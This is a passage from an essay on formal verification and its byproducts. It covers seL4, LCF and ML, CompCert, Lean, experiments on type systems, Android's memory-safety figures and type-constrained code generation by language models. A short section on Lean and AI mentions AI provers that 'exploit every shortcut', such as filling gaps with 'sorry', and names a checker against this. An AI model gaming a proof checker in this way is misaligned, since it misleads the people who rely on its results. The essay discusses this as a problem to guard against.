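CHERI also dropped PSOS's requirement that every operation use a capability, which had made PSOS hard to adopt. Existing operating systems can run on CHERI with few changes, and programmers can add capabilities to the riskiest code first, such as network packet handling.

PSOS also had a commercial descendant. Neumann and Feiertag trace Honeywell's Secure Ada Target and LOCK systems, and later the Sidewinder firewall from Honeywell's offshoot Secure Computing Corporation, partly to the PSOS idea of giving every object an enforced type. They helped design PSOS, so their account of its influence deserves a little more caution than Rushby's account of what influenced his own work.

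### seL4

By 1987, researchers at the University of Texas had used the Boyer–Moore prover to verify KIT, a small kernel, down to its assembly code. KIT could schedule tasks, pass one-word messages between them and keep them isolated, but it was far from a practical system. Proof of a kernel that people might deploy came in 2009, 36 years after SRI started on PSOS, when a team at NICTA, a government-funded Australian research centre, verified seL4.

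The seL4 team had two advantages over UCLA and Ford Aerospace. Proof assistants had improved, and kernel designers had learned to move services such as file systems out of the kernel, leaving less to verify. seL4 consists of several thousand lines of C, and its proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, is many times longer. The proof shows functional correctness, meaning that the C code behaves only in ways the specification allows. The KSOS project had managed this only for a toy example.

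Gerwin Klein, who led the proof, answered "Not yet, really" to the question of whether it meant that seL4 was secure. The specification describes what the kernel will do for every input, but someone still has to show that this behaviour is secure. Klein says that reasoning about the specification is orders of magnitude easier than reasoning directly about the code. The team later used this approach to prove, among other things, a version of noninterference, which shows that seL4 can prevent information from flowing between components. That proof did not cover timing leaks of the kind described above.

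University of Washington notes cite an estimate of 25 to 30 person-years for seL4, and about 10 if the team did it again. If that is right, well over half of the effort went into learning and tools that a second attempt could reuse. The same notes give 3 person-years for the 6,500 lines of Ironclad, a later verified system that relied on an SMT solver. The two systems do different jobs, so this is only a rough sign that verification takes less effort than it did. Either way, UCLA's four to five person-years were unlikely to be enough.

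The proof exposed bugs in the code and the design that testing had missed. The 2009 version assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the kernel's few hundred lines of assembly code and its start-up code were correct. For some processors, the team later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled program against the C code. The proofs still cover only particular processors. seL4 is now an open-source project supported by a foundation, and none of the 1970s kernels reached that stage. Perrine thought in 2002 that KSOS and SCOMP were mostly forgotten.

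### Attacks and audits

DARPA tested seL4 and other verified software against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers rebuilt the software of vehicles including a small drone and an unmanned helicopter, and a red team tried to take them over. In one test, the red team started with control of one part of the helicopter's software. It could crash that part but could not break out into the rest of the system.

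Landwehr wrote in 1981 that every serious attempt he knew of to penetrate a system had succeeded, so this is a striking change. I would still not give the proofs all the credit. The researchers also redesigned the vehicles' software to isolate its components, which would have helped even with an unverified kernel. A real attacker may also have more time than a red team.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues audited IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate, for example to store data reliably. They found bugs that could crash servers or give users wrong answers, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, and they came from false assumptions about components such as the network, the file system or the verification tools.

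The false assumption that let the KSOS prover accept bad formulas was the same kind of mistake, made almost forty years earlier, and better provers had not eliminated such mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs through code review and ordinary testing, and they built a toolkit for testing the boundary between verified code and everything else.

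## Tracing origins: what proof assistants from LCF to Lean led to

The proof assistants used in the kernel projects have lasted longer than most of the kernels. Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, descends from LCF, which Robin Milner built in the 1970s to prove facts about programs. LCF also led to the programming language ML, whose ideas have reached many programmers who have never heard of LCF. This lineage doesn't show that the later work depended on LCF, so at each step it matters who else was close to the same idea.

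### Theorems that only the rules can make

Milner's first proof checker, at Stanford, stored its proofs and kept running out of memory. At Edinburgh, between 1973 and 1978, his group solved this with an abstract type, which is a kind of data that the rest of a program can create and use only through a fixed list of functions. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, give the example of a dictionary. Programmers can add and look up words without knowing how the dictionary stores them. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type, with the inference rules of his logic as the functions that create theorems.

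Here is a toy version in Standard ML, a later form of Milner's language. Every theorem in it has the form "n is even", and its two rules are that 0 is even and that if n is even, so is n + 2.

```
abstype thm = Even of int
with
  val zero = Even 0
  fun addTwo (Even n) = Even (n + 2)
  fun statement (Even n) = Int.toString n ^ " is even"
end

fun prove n = if n = 0 then zero else addTwo (prove (n - 2))
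```

The compiler makes `Even` unavailable to code after `end`, so `Even 7` does not compile there. That code can get theorems only through `zero` and `addTwo`. For example, `addTwo (addTwo zero)` gives the theorem that 4 is even. This value contains the number 4 but no record of the proof steps, which Milner left out to save memory.

The last line shows why this is useful. `prove` is ordinary code outside the protected part, and it has a bug. `prove 4` works, but `prove 7` counts down through 5, 3 and 1, misses 0 and keeps going. It may run until it crashes, but it cannot return the theorem that 7 is even. LCF's users wrote much cleverer search programs, called tactics, and had to trust only the rules and the compiler, not the tactics.

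Nobody declared types for `prove` either. The compiler works out that it takes a whole number and returns a theorem, which is called type inference. Milner's version was also polymorphic, so one function could reverse both lists of numbers and lists of theorems. MacQueen, Harper and Reppy (2020), in *The History of Standard ML*, explain that this suited people typing commands into a prover. They also trace the trapping of failures to this use, since a tactic often fails and the program then has to try another. Milner said the type system's purpose was to ensure that "a well-typed program cannot perform faulty proofs".

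*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, points out that this design shifts the burden of trust to the type checker. ML's designers soon found that polymorphic types were unsound when combined with mutable variables, because a program could store a value of one type and read it back as another. In LCF, this could have let a program forge a theorem. The designers added an awkward restriction, and the search for a better one went on for years. *Isabelle*, an early paper on that system, reports that LCF users found a serious bug about once a year. Even so, Paulson and colleagues credit the small protected kernel for the good soundness record of modern provers.

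### ML leaves the prover

Milner noticed almost immediately that the type checker was useful beyond theorem proving. *When was ML invented?* (2012) quotes his 1978 paper, which calls the type checker "a valuable filter which traps a significant proportion of programming errors". He gave no figures, and experiments that tried to measure the effect came decades later.

At first only LCF users could run ML. Luca Cardelli, a graduate student at Edinburgh, began a compiler for a standalone version in 1980, and by 1982 at least 23 sites had it. Milner proposed Standard ML in 1983. The French researchers who had been developing their own version continued separately with Caml, which became OCaml. Paulson (2022) calls the split "deeply unfortunate" in *Memories*.

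MacQueen and colleagues, who helped design Standard ML, count OCaml and F# as members of the ML family and say that Standard ML influenced Haskell and Scala. Designers may overstate their own language's influence, but the designers of the later languages mostly agree. Don Syme began F# as a version of Caml for Microsoft's .NET platform. Haskell's designers also acknowledge Milner's type system, although their closest model was the language Miranda. Rust's reference manual lists Standard ML and OCaml as influences for data types, pattern matching and type inference.

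Only the last of Rust's three borrowings goes back to LCF. Data types with pattern matching, which let a programmer list the forms a value can take and handle each one separately, came into Standard ML mainly from the language HOPE. Another Edinburgh group developed HOPE out of research on transforming programs, which was also formal work but did not involve building a prover.

Other people were also close to several of LCF's ideas. Milner said that ML derived from the earlier languages ISWIM, POP-2 and GEDANKEN. CLU, a language from Barbara Liskov's group at MIT, had a construct much like ML's abstract types. The logician Roger Hindley had published much the same method of type inference in 1969, for a system of logic rather than a programming language. LCF supplied a reason to put polymorphism, inference and abstract types into one working language in the mid-1970s. Somebody else would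 probably have done this eventually, perhaps many years later, but we can't determine from the documents how long it would have taken.

### The other provers

The line from LCF to later proof assistants is easier to follow because the same people built several of them. Mike Gordon, one of LCF's designers, launched the HOL system in 1986 to verify hardware. By 1991 more than 80 projects were using it. Paulson, who had worked on LCF at Cambridge, built Isabelle to support many logics. Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand built Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025.

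Coq descends less directly from LCF than HOL does. It belongs to a separate tradition of constructive logic, in which the system stores each proof as an object and a small kernel checks it again. Coq therefore gave up Milner's memory saving but kept the idea of a small trusted core. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started work in 1967 on Automath, a system for checking written mathematics with a small program, so machine-checked proof would very likely exist even without LCF and the hope of verifying software.

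People have used Isabelle to verify cryptographic protocols, seL4, and part of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. They did much of this work by hand, and Isabelle has remained a tool for specialists, as the theory predicted.

### CompCert and the random programs

Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified most of the C compiler CompCert in Coq, which then translated the verified parts into Caml. Both Coq and Caml descend from LCF.

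A compiler turns source code into machine code, and a proof about the source may not hold for the machine code if the compiler has an error. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, proved that if a program never does anything undefined, such as reading outside an array, any code CompCert produces from it behaves as the source program should. He notes that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem, so the compiler's usefulness has to be tested.

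The 2009 version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years. Proof made up 76 per cent of the lines and the compiler itself 14 per cent. By 2011 the total had risen to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy's talk *Verifying a compiler*), and by 2018 to around 100,000 lines and six person-years (the Hasp Project's course slides *Formal Verification of Compilers*). On a small set of test programs, the compiled code was 7 per cent slower than code from the standard compiler GCC at its first optimization level and 12 per cent slower at its second.

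Leroy's compiler, CompCert, uses an unverified program to decide which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers, because the method for doing this well is hard to prove correct. A small verified checker then confirms that no two values in use at the same time share a register, and compilation stops if the check fails. Tegmark and Omohundro want to treat AI systems the same way, with a trusted check on untrusted work. The approach works well in CompCert because the condition to check is short and exact.

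*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program must have exactly one correct result, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler disagreed with the rest, it was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to eleven compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

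CompCert was one of the eleven. The researchers found six wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end. One made the compiled program compare −1 with 0 or 1 the wrong way round. Two more bugs came from the verified side, so the result often summarized as "no bugs in the verified part" is only nearly right. CompCert produced PowerPC instructions containing numbers too large for the 16 bits available, because its formal description of the processor left out that limit. The proof was valid for the processor as described. The assembler, which handles the next step, rejected the instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

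After Leroy's team had fixed the front end, about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the development version. Csmith found bugs in the middle, optimizing stage of all ten other compilers but none in CompCert's. This is some of the best evidence that the guarantee of a full proof holds in practice. Part of the difference may come from CompCert's simpler optimizations, and Csmith did not test floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. A comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, apparently by one of CompCert's developers, reports that Csmith later found missing cases that made versions 2.0 and 2.1 stop with an internal error, which is inconvenient but consistent with the theorem.

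### How Lean changed direction

Leonardo de Moura's first job was at SRI, the laboratory that had designed PSOS and later built the PVS proof assistant. He learned about solvers and theorem provers there, then moved to Microsoft in 2006 and started Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 was very good at finding bugs, but when it was used to verify whole programs, a minor edit to the code could break its proofs, as de Moura (2025) recalls in *Lean*. In 2013 he began Lean to combine automatic proving with proofs that people guide.

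Accounts of Lean's original purpose differ. Microsoft Research's project page, *Lean*, describes an effort to help mathematicians and engineers with complex mathematics, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) also says Lean began as an aid to mathematicians. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), whose author sits on an advisory board for Lean, says that de Moura developed it to certify bug-free code. In remarks Neto transcribed in *The original motivation for creating Lean was software verification*, one of Lean's developers describes "having impact in mathematics that we never dreamt of". The developers' version deserves more weight, especially since it fits de Moura's earlier work. Lean therefore began as another attempt at the grand ambition, and its mathematical use is a byproduct in the strict sense.

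Gigante (2026), in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, interviewed de Moura about Lean's later development. The second version of Lean, from 2015, had perhaps thirty users. In the summer of 2017 the developers moved most of the mathematics into a separate library, mathlib, and mathematicians soon joined. *What is the point of computers?* (2021), by one of these mathematicians, recalls that they built the library on the classical logic that most mathematicians use, and that each successful project attracted more people. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that mathlib grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in two years. Lean 4 was not compatible with the older version, so volunteers converted more than a million lines, finishing in 2023.

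In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician who still had small doubts about one of his own proofs, challenged the community to check it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so, and it needed only minor corrections. In de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), a talk from May, he put mathlib at 2.2 million lines and over 270,000 theorems. (The lower figure of 1.6 million quoted earlier may be older or leave out some kinds of line.)

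Philanthropists paid for much of the later growth. Charles Hoskinson gave 20 million dollars for a Lean centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2021, and Simons Foundation International gave 5 million to the non-profit that has developed Lean since 2023. De Moura says the non-profit could not run without such money. Lean's present value is therefore partly due to these donors and to the mathematicians who built mathlib, not only to research on software verification. Without Lean, mathematicians might have gathered around Isabelle or Coq, which could already check serious mathematics, though neither had attracted them in comparable numbers.

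### Lean and AI

A proof checker provides an excellent training signal for AI. The model generates a proof, and its reward depends on whether Lean accepts it. No person has to grade the answer, and a persuasive but wrong argument gets no reward. According to de Moura, every AI system that has reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with formal proofs has used Lean.

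| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof (Google DeepMind) | Silver standard at the IMO |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9 per cent on miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems |
| 2025 | Aristotle (Harmonic) | Gold standard at the IMO |
| 2025 | Seed Prover (ByteDance) | Silver standard at the IMO in de Moura's May 2026 talk, though he had called it gold in March |
| 2025 | Axiom | All 12 problems of that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates |
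| December 2025 | Aristotle | A conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for more than 30 years |
| Early 2026 | ChatGPT, with Lean | Erdős Problem 1196, open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes of computing |

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) claims that mathematicians trust a proof that compiles against mathlib at least as much as the strictest peer review. That holds only for a finished proof of the right statement. Lean lets a user fill a gap with the word `sorry`, so a file can contain many checked pieces without proving its main theorem. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) gives an example from Problem 6 of the 2009 IMO, where the parts that Aristotle helped verify did not make up a complete proof. De Moura expects AI systems in training to "exploit every shortcut", and his talk presents Comparator, a tool that takes a problem file with gaps and checks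 whether a submitted solution really fills them.

Someone also has to compare the formal statement with the original question. The mathematician Terence Tao did this for Aristotle's December result, and it was all he needed to check. Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, submitted on 6 October 2026 and listed in the references of *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), concerns a similar problem. According to its subtitle, checking an AI system's formal version of a proof does not guarantee the proof in ordinary language.

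This byproduct can both help and harm AI safety. De Moura calls Lean's kernel "AI safety infrastructure", and guaranteed-safe AI would need something like it. But the same kernel helps companies build more capable AI. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, quoted on Lean's website, says Lean's extensibility and verification played a key role in building AlphaProof. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous should count part of Lean's value as harm, so some of the 100 units in the earlier made-up example could be negative.

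The size of this downside depends on what AI companies would have done without Lean. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold standard at the IMO, writing their proofs in ordinary English, so Lean was helpful but not essential for olympiad problems. It may matter more for research, because few people will want to referee a machine's 166-page proof, and without a checker neither the company nor the model would get reliable feedback on whether it is correct.

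## Experiments and bug counts: type systems in mainstream languages

Since Milner's work on ML, researchers have tried to measure how much type checkers help programmers, using experiments, public code and security bulletins. The benefit they find depends heavily on which errors they count.

### A proof at every compilation

A type system lets a compiler prove a narrow property of a program every time someone compiles it. *To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) gives a small example in TypeScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript with type annotations.

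```
function addNumbers(x: number, y: number) {
  return x + y;
}
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

Without the two `: number` annotations this is ordinary JavaScript, which turns the 3 into text, joins it to the "0" and prints 30. With them, the compiler rejects the last line, because each call must pass arguments of the declared types and "0" is text. The compiler also has a rule that adding two numbers gives a number, so the function returns a number for every pair of numbers. As in Hoare's division proof, this conclusion covers every input that meets a precondition, here that x and y are numbers. But the conclusion is very weak, since a function that subtracted y from x would pass the same check.

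Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software, extends this approach to memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. In C and C++ the programmer decides when to free a piece of memory, and a mistake can let an attacker read secrets or take over the program. In Rust each value has one owner, a variable, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through references. At any moment there may be many read-only references or a single reference that can write, but not both, and no reference may outlast the value. The compiler rejects this program, which breaks the rule about reading and writing:

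```
fn main() {
    let mut names = vec![String::from("Ada")];
    let first = &names[0];
    names.push(String::from("Alan"));
    println!("{}", first);
}
```

`first` is a reference to the first name in the list, and `push` adds a second name. The list has room for only one, so `push` has to move the list to a larger block of memory and free the old block. That would leave `first` pointing at memory that may now hold something else. The equivalent C++ program compiles and might print the right name during testing. In Rust, the programmer can fix this by printing the first name before adding the second.

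If the list had room for ten names, `push` would not move anything and the program would be safe, but Rust rejects that version too. Rust also leaves some checks until the program runs. For example, the compiler doesn't prove that `names[i]` stays inside the list, so it inserts a test that stops the program if `i` is too large. Programmers can also mark blocks of code as `unsafe` and use operations there that the compiler cannot check, so Rust's guarantee depends partly on those programmers writing the blocks correctly.

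### Timing programmers

In 2010, Stefan Hanenberg of the University of Duisburg-Essen published an experiment comparing two versions of Purity, a language he had built for the purpose. The static version checks types before the program runs, and the dynamic version finds type errors only while it runs. *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems* (Wadler, 2011) reports that 24 people used the static version and 25 the dynamic one. They wrote a scanner, which splits a text into words and symbols, and a parser, which decides whether these form a valid program. Hanenberg measured how long people took to write the scanner and how many tests the parser passed after 27 hours.

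In Hanenberg's experiment, the group using a dynamically typed language finished the scanner in 5.2 hours on average, significantly faster than the group using a statically typed one, and the parsers did not differ significantly in quality. Hanenberg had expected static types to help. The blog post *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2012) includes his warning that one experiment cannot support general conclusions.

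He and his colleagues then ran more experiments with shorter tasks, most of them comparing Java with Groovy. Groovy can run essentially the same code as Java without the type declarations, so the two languages differ in little else. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) summarises the series and describes its last experiment in detail. *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022), a later comparison of JavaScript and TypeScript projects, gives the number of participants and tasks in that experiment.

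| Year | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 49 | Write a scanner and a parser | Dynamic faster on the scanner, no significant difference on the parser |
| 2011 | 27 | Short tasks in which Java needs explicit type conversions | Static slower on trivial tasks, no significant difference on longer ones |
| 2012 | 31 | Fix errors in existing code | Static faster for type errors, not for errors of meaning |
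| 2012 | 27 | Use unfamiliar code that has no documentation | Static faster on three tasks, dynamic on two |
| 2012–13 | 36 | Nine tasks of the previous two kinds | Static faster on six, including both that involved type errors |

The results look more consistent when we sort them by task. Static types saved time when people had to navigate someone else's code or fix a type error, but slowed them down when they wrote small programs from scratch. Static types didn't help in either experiment on errors of meaning, such as calling an object's functions in the wrong order. The theory predicts this, because the type checker has no information about what the program is for. Hanenberg and colleagues also found that people using the dynamic language looked at different files more often, perhaps to make up for the missing declarations.

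This pattern comes partly from exploratory analysis done after the results were in, so it deserves less confidence than the individual results. Type declarations may also help people who read them, even if no compiler checks them. An older experiment by Lutz Prechelt and Walter Tichy (1998) separated the effect of checking from that of the declarations themselves. Their 34 participants used two versions of C, and the programs included type annotations in both, but only one version checked the types of values passed to functions. The checks saved significant time on one of two tasks. It Will Never Work in Theory's *To Type or Not to Type* (2021) mentions a 2015 experiment that tested whether the benefit came from code completion, since an editor can suggest more when it knows the types. Completion was apparently not the reason.

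### Bugs in public code

Repositories contain far more code than any laboratory can collect, but programmers choose their own languages, so some languages may attract more careful programmers or easier projects. In 2014, Baishakhi Ray and colleagues compared languages by the bug fixes recorded in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found strongly typed languages modestly better. In 2019, Emery Berger and colleagues tried to reproduce the study and largely failed, so the 2014 result gives little support for even a modest effect.

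*A Comparative Study of Programming Languages in Rosetta Code* (2014) avoids part of the problem by comparing programs for the same tasks, taken from a website that collects solutions in many languages. It found fewer failures in statically and strongly typed languages. It could not measure how long the programs took to write, and the volunteers still chose which language to write in.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a type checker would have caught 400 fixed bugs, which they sampled from 398 JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix. One of them added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran TypeScript and Flow, Facebook's type checker for JavaScript, to see whether they reported an error. He allowed ten minutes per bug at first, then returned to the 18 he hadn't settled.

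Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11.5 to 18.5 per cent. They caught mostly the same bugs, 63 in total. Logic errors and other departures from the program's intended behaviour made up 78 per cent of the bugs that neither could catch.

They argue that 15 per cent is an underestimate, because every bug in the sample had already got past its author and often past tests and reviewers too. In a project with types, the compiler would also have caught many errors before anyone else saw them. That seems right, but the method has a bias in the other direction. The annotator knew where the bug was and what the fix looked like, while a programmer at the time would have had to annotate the code properly without that help. The researchers reply that a team already using types would have had most of the annotations in place, and that the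 change introducing a bug was typically about ten lines long.

The comparison of two versions of TypeScript in "To Type or Not to Type" may be the most useful result for anyone designing such tools. Version 2.0 added an option that requires programmers to state which variables may be empty, and it caught 22 more of the 400 bugs than version 1.8, an increase of 58 per cent. Checking this single property accounted for over a third of the bugs version 2.0 caught. Memory safety is a much more consequential property of the same kind, and Google has published several years of figures on it.

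### Android's security faults

Android's security bulletins list vulnerabilities, or faults that an attacker could exploit. Around 2019 the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most old code unchanged. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), a later Google update (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) report the results.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities |
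|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76 per cent |
| 2022 | 85 | 36 per cent |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24 per cent |
| 2025 | – | under 20 per cent |

The count is better evidence than the share, which people usually quote, because a share can also fall when other faults become more common. The figures imply that vulnerabilities of other kinds rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. If they had stayed at 70, the 2022 share would have been about 55 per cent instead of 36. The count still fell by over 60 per cent in those three years, and it kept falling afterwards apart from a slight rise in 2023.

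The count fell quickly even though old C++ code remains in Android. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities disappear as people find and fix them. If vulnerabilities survive for 2.5 years on average and decay exponentially, the number left after t years is proportional to e^(−t/2.5). After five years, the number per line has fallen by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4. With the longer lifetimes measured in a study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4. Most vulnerabilities are therefore in recent code, and a team can prevent most of them by changing how it writes new code.

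Over the same years, Google also put a hardened memory allocator called Scudo on Android devices, added tools that detect memory errors on phones in use, and tested old code with more random inputs. Google argues that these measures alone cannot explain the drop, since other projects adopted them without seeing a similar shift in their mix of vulnerabilities. It also says that the correlation may not be causal and that the drop may have other explanations.

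More importantly, "memory-safe languages" includes Java and Kotlin as well as Rust. Google announced Rust support for Android only in 2021, and in the 2022 release Rust made up about 21 per cent of new code in C, C++ and Rust. Much of the early fall therefore probably had little to do with Rust. Java's memory safety depends partly on types and partly on a garbage collector, which frees unused memory while the program runs. Lisp had one around 1960, before Floyd and Hoare published their papers, so it would be wrong to credit the whole decline to formal methods.

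Direct comparisons of Rust with C and C++ don't have this problem. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical density of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust code is young, so some of its vulnerabilities may still be undiscovered. But even if nine more exist, the density would be 2 per million, still 500 times lower. Differences between the components could explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of hundreds.

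The one Rust fault was in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, and came from an unsafe block. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Google fixed the fault before any public release, and Scudo, Android's hardened memory allocator, would have made it impossible to exploit anyway, so the older defences are still useful.

Google does not seem to have published a share for 2026 yet, and the monthly bulletins are a poor substitute. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 25 fixes for October. *Google opravil v Androidu přes 200 bezpečnostních děr najednou* (Centrum.cz, 2026), a Czech news article, counts 215 for November, including those in the Linux kernel and chip makers' components.

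The worst fault in November was a memory error in old C++ code. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), it was in a file that helps create previews of photos and videos and has a 2017 copyright notice, and an attacker could use it without the phone's owner tapping anything. Vulnerabilities become less common on average as code ages, but some survive for years. The fix added a check before the program converts a signed number into an unsigned size. C++ does this conversion silently, turning a negative number into a huge positive one. Rust makes the programmer write the conversion out, and safe Rust code would have stopped instead of writing outside its block of memory.

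There is also a lot of C and C++ outside Android's main code. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) reports that Google has added a Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem, whose software still includes tens of megabytes of compiled C and C++.

### Why the laboratory and Android differ

The experiments found small effects that changed direction from task to task, while the Android figures show a very large one. I think the results differ mainly because they compare different things. A program in Groovy or Purity without static types is still memory-safe. If it uses a value of the wrong type, it usually stops with an error message, and a test is likely to reveal the mistake. The experiments therefore compared an early check with a late one. Moving from C++ to Rust adds a check that C++ lacks, for a memory error that may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

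The measurements differ too. The 2012–13 experiment gave participants a set of tests and timed them until their programs passed all of them, so everyone finished with the same measured quality. This design can show whether a type system speeds programmers up or slows them down, but not whether fewer faults remain after the tests pass. The 2010 experiment did measure quality, but a fault that occurs once in a thousand lines would rarely appear in a student's program of a few hundred lines, and nobody was attacking the programs.

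Google's figures have the opposite weakness, since nobody assigned languages at random. Vander Stoep reports that reviewers spend about 25 per cent less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes, and that engineers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures seem to contradict the 2010 experiment, in which types slowed people down. The comparison matches changes by size, and many of the same engineers write both languages. But engineers may prefer Rust for new, self-contained components and have to use C++ to change complicated old ones. So I'd put much less weight on the productivity figures than on the vulnerability density, where the difference is far too large for such a selection effect to explain.

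This supports the precedent argument's second premise, that the byproducts were valuable, but the conditions were rather special. Everyone wants memory safety, nobody has to write a specification for it, and C and C++ had left it to the programmer. It isn't clear how many other properties meet all three conditions. Most of the bugs in Gao and colleagues' sample concerned what a particular program was supposed to do, which no language designer can specify in advance.

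### Types and AI-written code

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short TypeScript exercises. On average, 94 per cent of the compilation errors in their code were type-checking failures and 6 per cent were syntax errors.

Their remedy uses the type system while the model is writing. A language model produces a program one token (a short piece of text) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens. After each choice, a checker tests whether any continuation could turn the unfinished program into a well-typed one. If none could, the checker sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses again. This is harder than ordinary type checking because the program is incomplete. In one exercise, CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`,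 where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. Without the constraint, the model closed the call, which gives a type error. With it, the checker searched for operations that turn a number into text, and the model wrote `.toString()` instead.

When models wrote or translated programs, the constraint removed roughly three quarters of the compilation errors on one benchmark and half on the other. Compared with the unconstrained models, correctness improved much less, by 3.5 per cent for writing programs from a description and 5 per cent for translating them from Python. It improved by 37 per cent for repairing programs that did not compile. The median exercise took 39 to 52 per cent longer with the constraint, though the implementation was not optimized.

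The results for one model show why the gain in correctness is so small. Without the constraint, Qwen2.5 32B made 636 attempts at one benchmark, and about 130 were wrong. Only 17 of these failed to compile, while the rest compiled but gave wrong answers. The constraint reduced the compile failures from 17 to 2 and raised the share of correct programs from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent, which is close to the largest gain possible from preventing compile failures.

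These models are far behind those of 2026, and the exercises are short. The researchers acknowledge that stronger models may make fewer type errors on such exercises, but cite compilation failure rates of 18 to 39 per cent for three leading models of the time on difficult Rust exercises. Later work, such as *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), builds on the same formal account of decoding. But constrained decoding needs access to a model's token probabilities, and an AI system that can run the compiler can also read the error messages and try again. It is therefore unclear how much the method would help the best current systems.

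Correcting one token can also cause a model to go wrong later in the program. In one case, the checker stopped CodeLlama from calling a function that didn't exist, and the model then wrote a long chain of pointless text conversions without finishing the program. In another, a model wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor but left some inputs without a result. The checker did not allow the function to end there, so the model added `return 1`. That value was sensible, but `return 7` would also have passed the type check.

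## Industrial case reports: sound static analysis in safety-critical code

Abstract interpretation can prove that a variable stays below 100, whereas a type checker can usually prove only that it holds a whole number. It works on existing C programs without annotations from the programmer. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory in 1977, and in 2003 an analyser based on it checked the flight-control software of an Airbus airliner.

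### Calculating with ranges

The simplest version gives each variable an interval that covers every value it could have at a given point in any run. Consider this loop:

```
int x = 0;
while (x < 100) {
    x = x + 1;
}
```

The analyser adds 1 to an interval by adding 1 to both ends. The test `x < 100` cuts off everything above 99. The program can reach the top of the loop from the first line or from the end of a pass, so the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers both cases. If X is the interval for `x` at the top of the loop, then

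X = [0, 0] ∪ ((X ∩ (−∞, 99]) + 1),

where ∩ keeps the overlap of two intervals and ∪ joins them. An interval is a safe answer if it contains everything on the right-hand side, because it then covers the starting value and no pass can leave it.

Recalculating from [0, 0] gives [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on up to [0, 100]. That takes a hundred rounds, and a loop with a limit of a billion would take a billion. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues explain the Cousots' two-part solution in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*. Widening sets any bound that is still changing to infinity. Narrowing then uses the equation to replace an infinite bound with a finite one.

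| Step | Right-hand side | Interval for `x` at the top of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | [0, 0] |
| Widening | [0, 1] | [0, ∞), because the upper bound moved |
| Check | [0, 100] | [0, ∞), which is safe because it contains [0, 100] |
| Narrowing | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| Check | [0, 100] | [0, 100], so the analyser stops |

The number of steps no longer depends on the limit. Inside the loop `x` lies between 0 and 99, so a program can safely use it there to index an array of 100 elements. After the loop `x` is 100. The range [0, 100] serves the same purpose as the equation in Hoare's division proof, but the analyser calculated the range, whereas Hoare had to think of the equation himself.

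Now add a second counter:

```
int x = 0, y = 0;
while (x < 100) {
    x = x + 1;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

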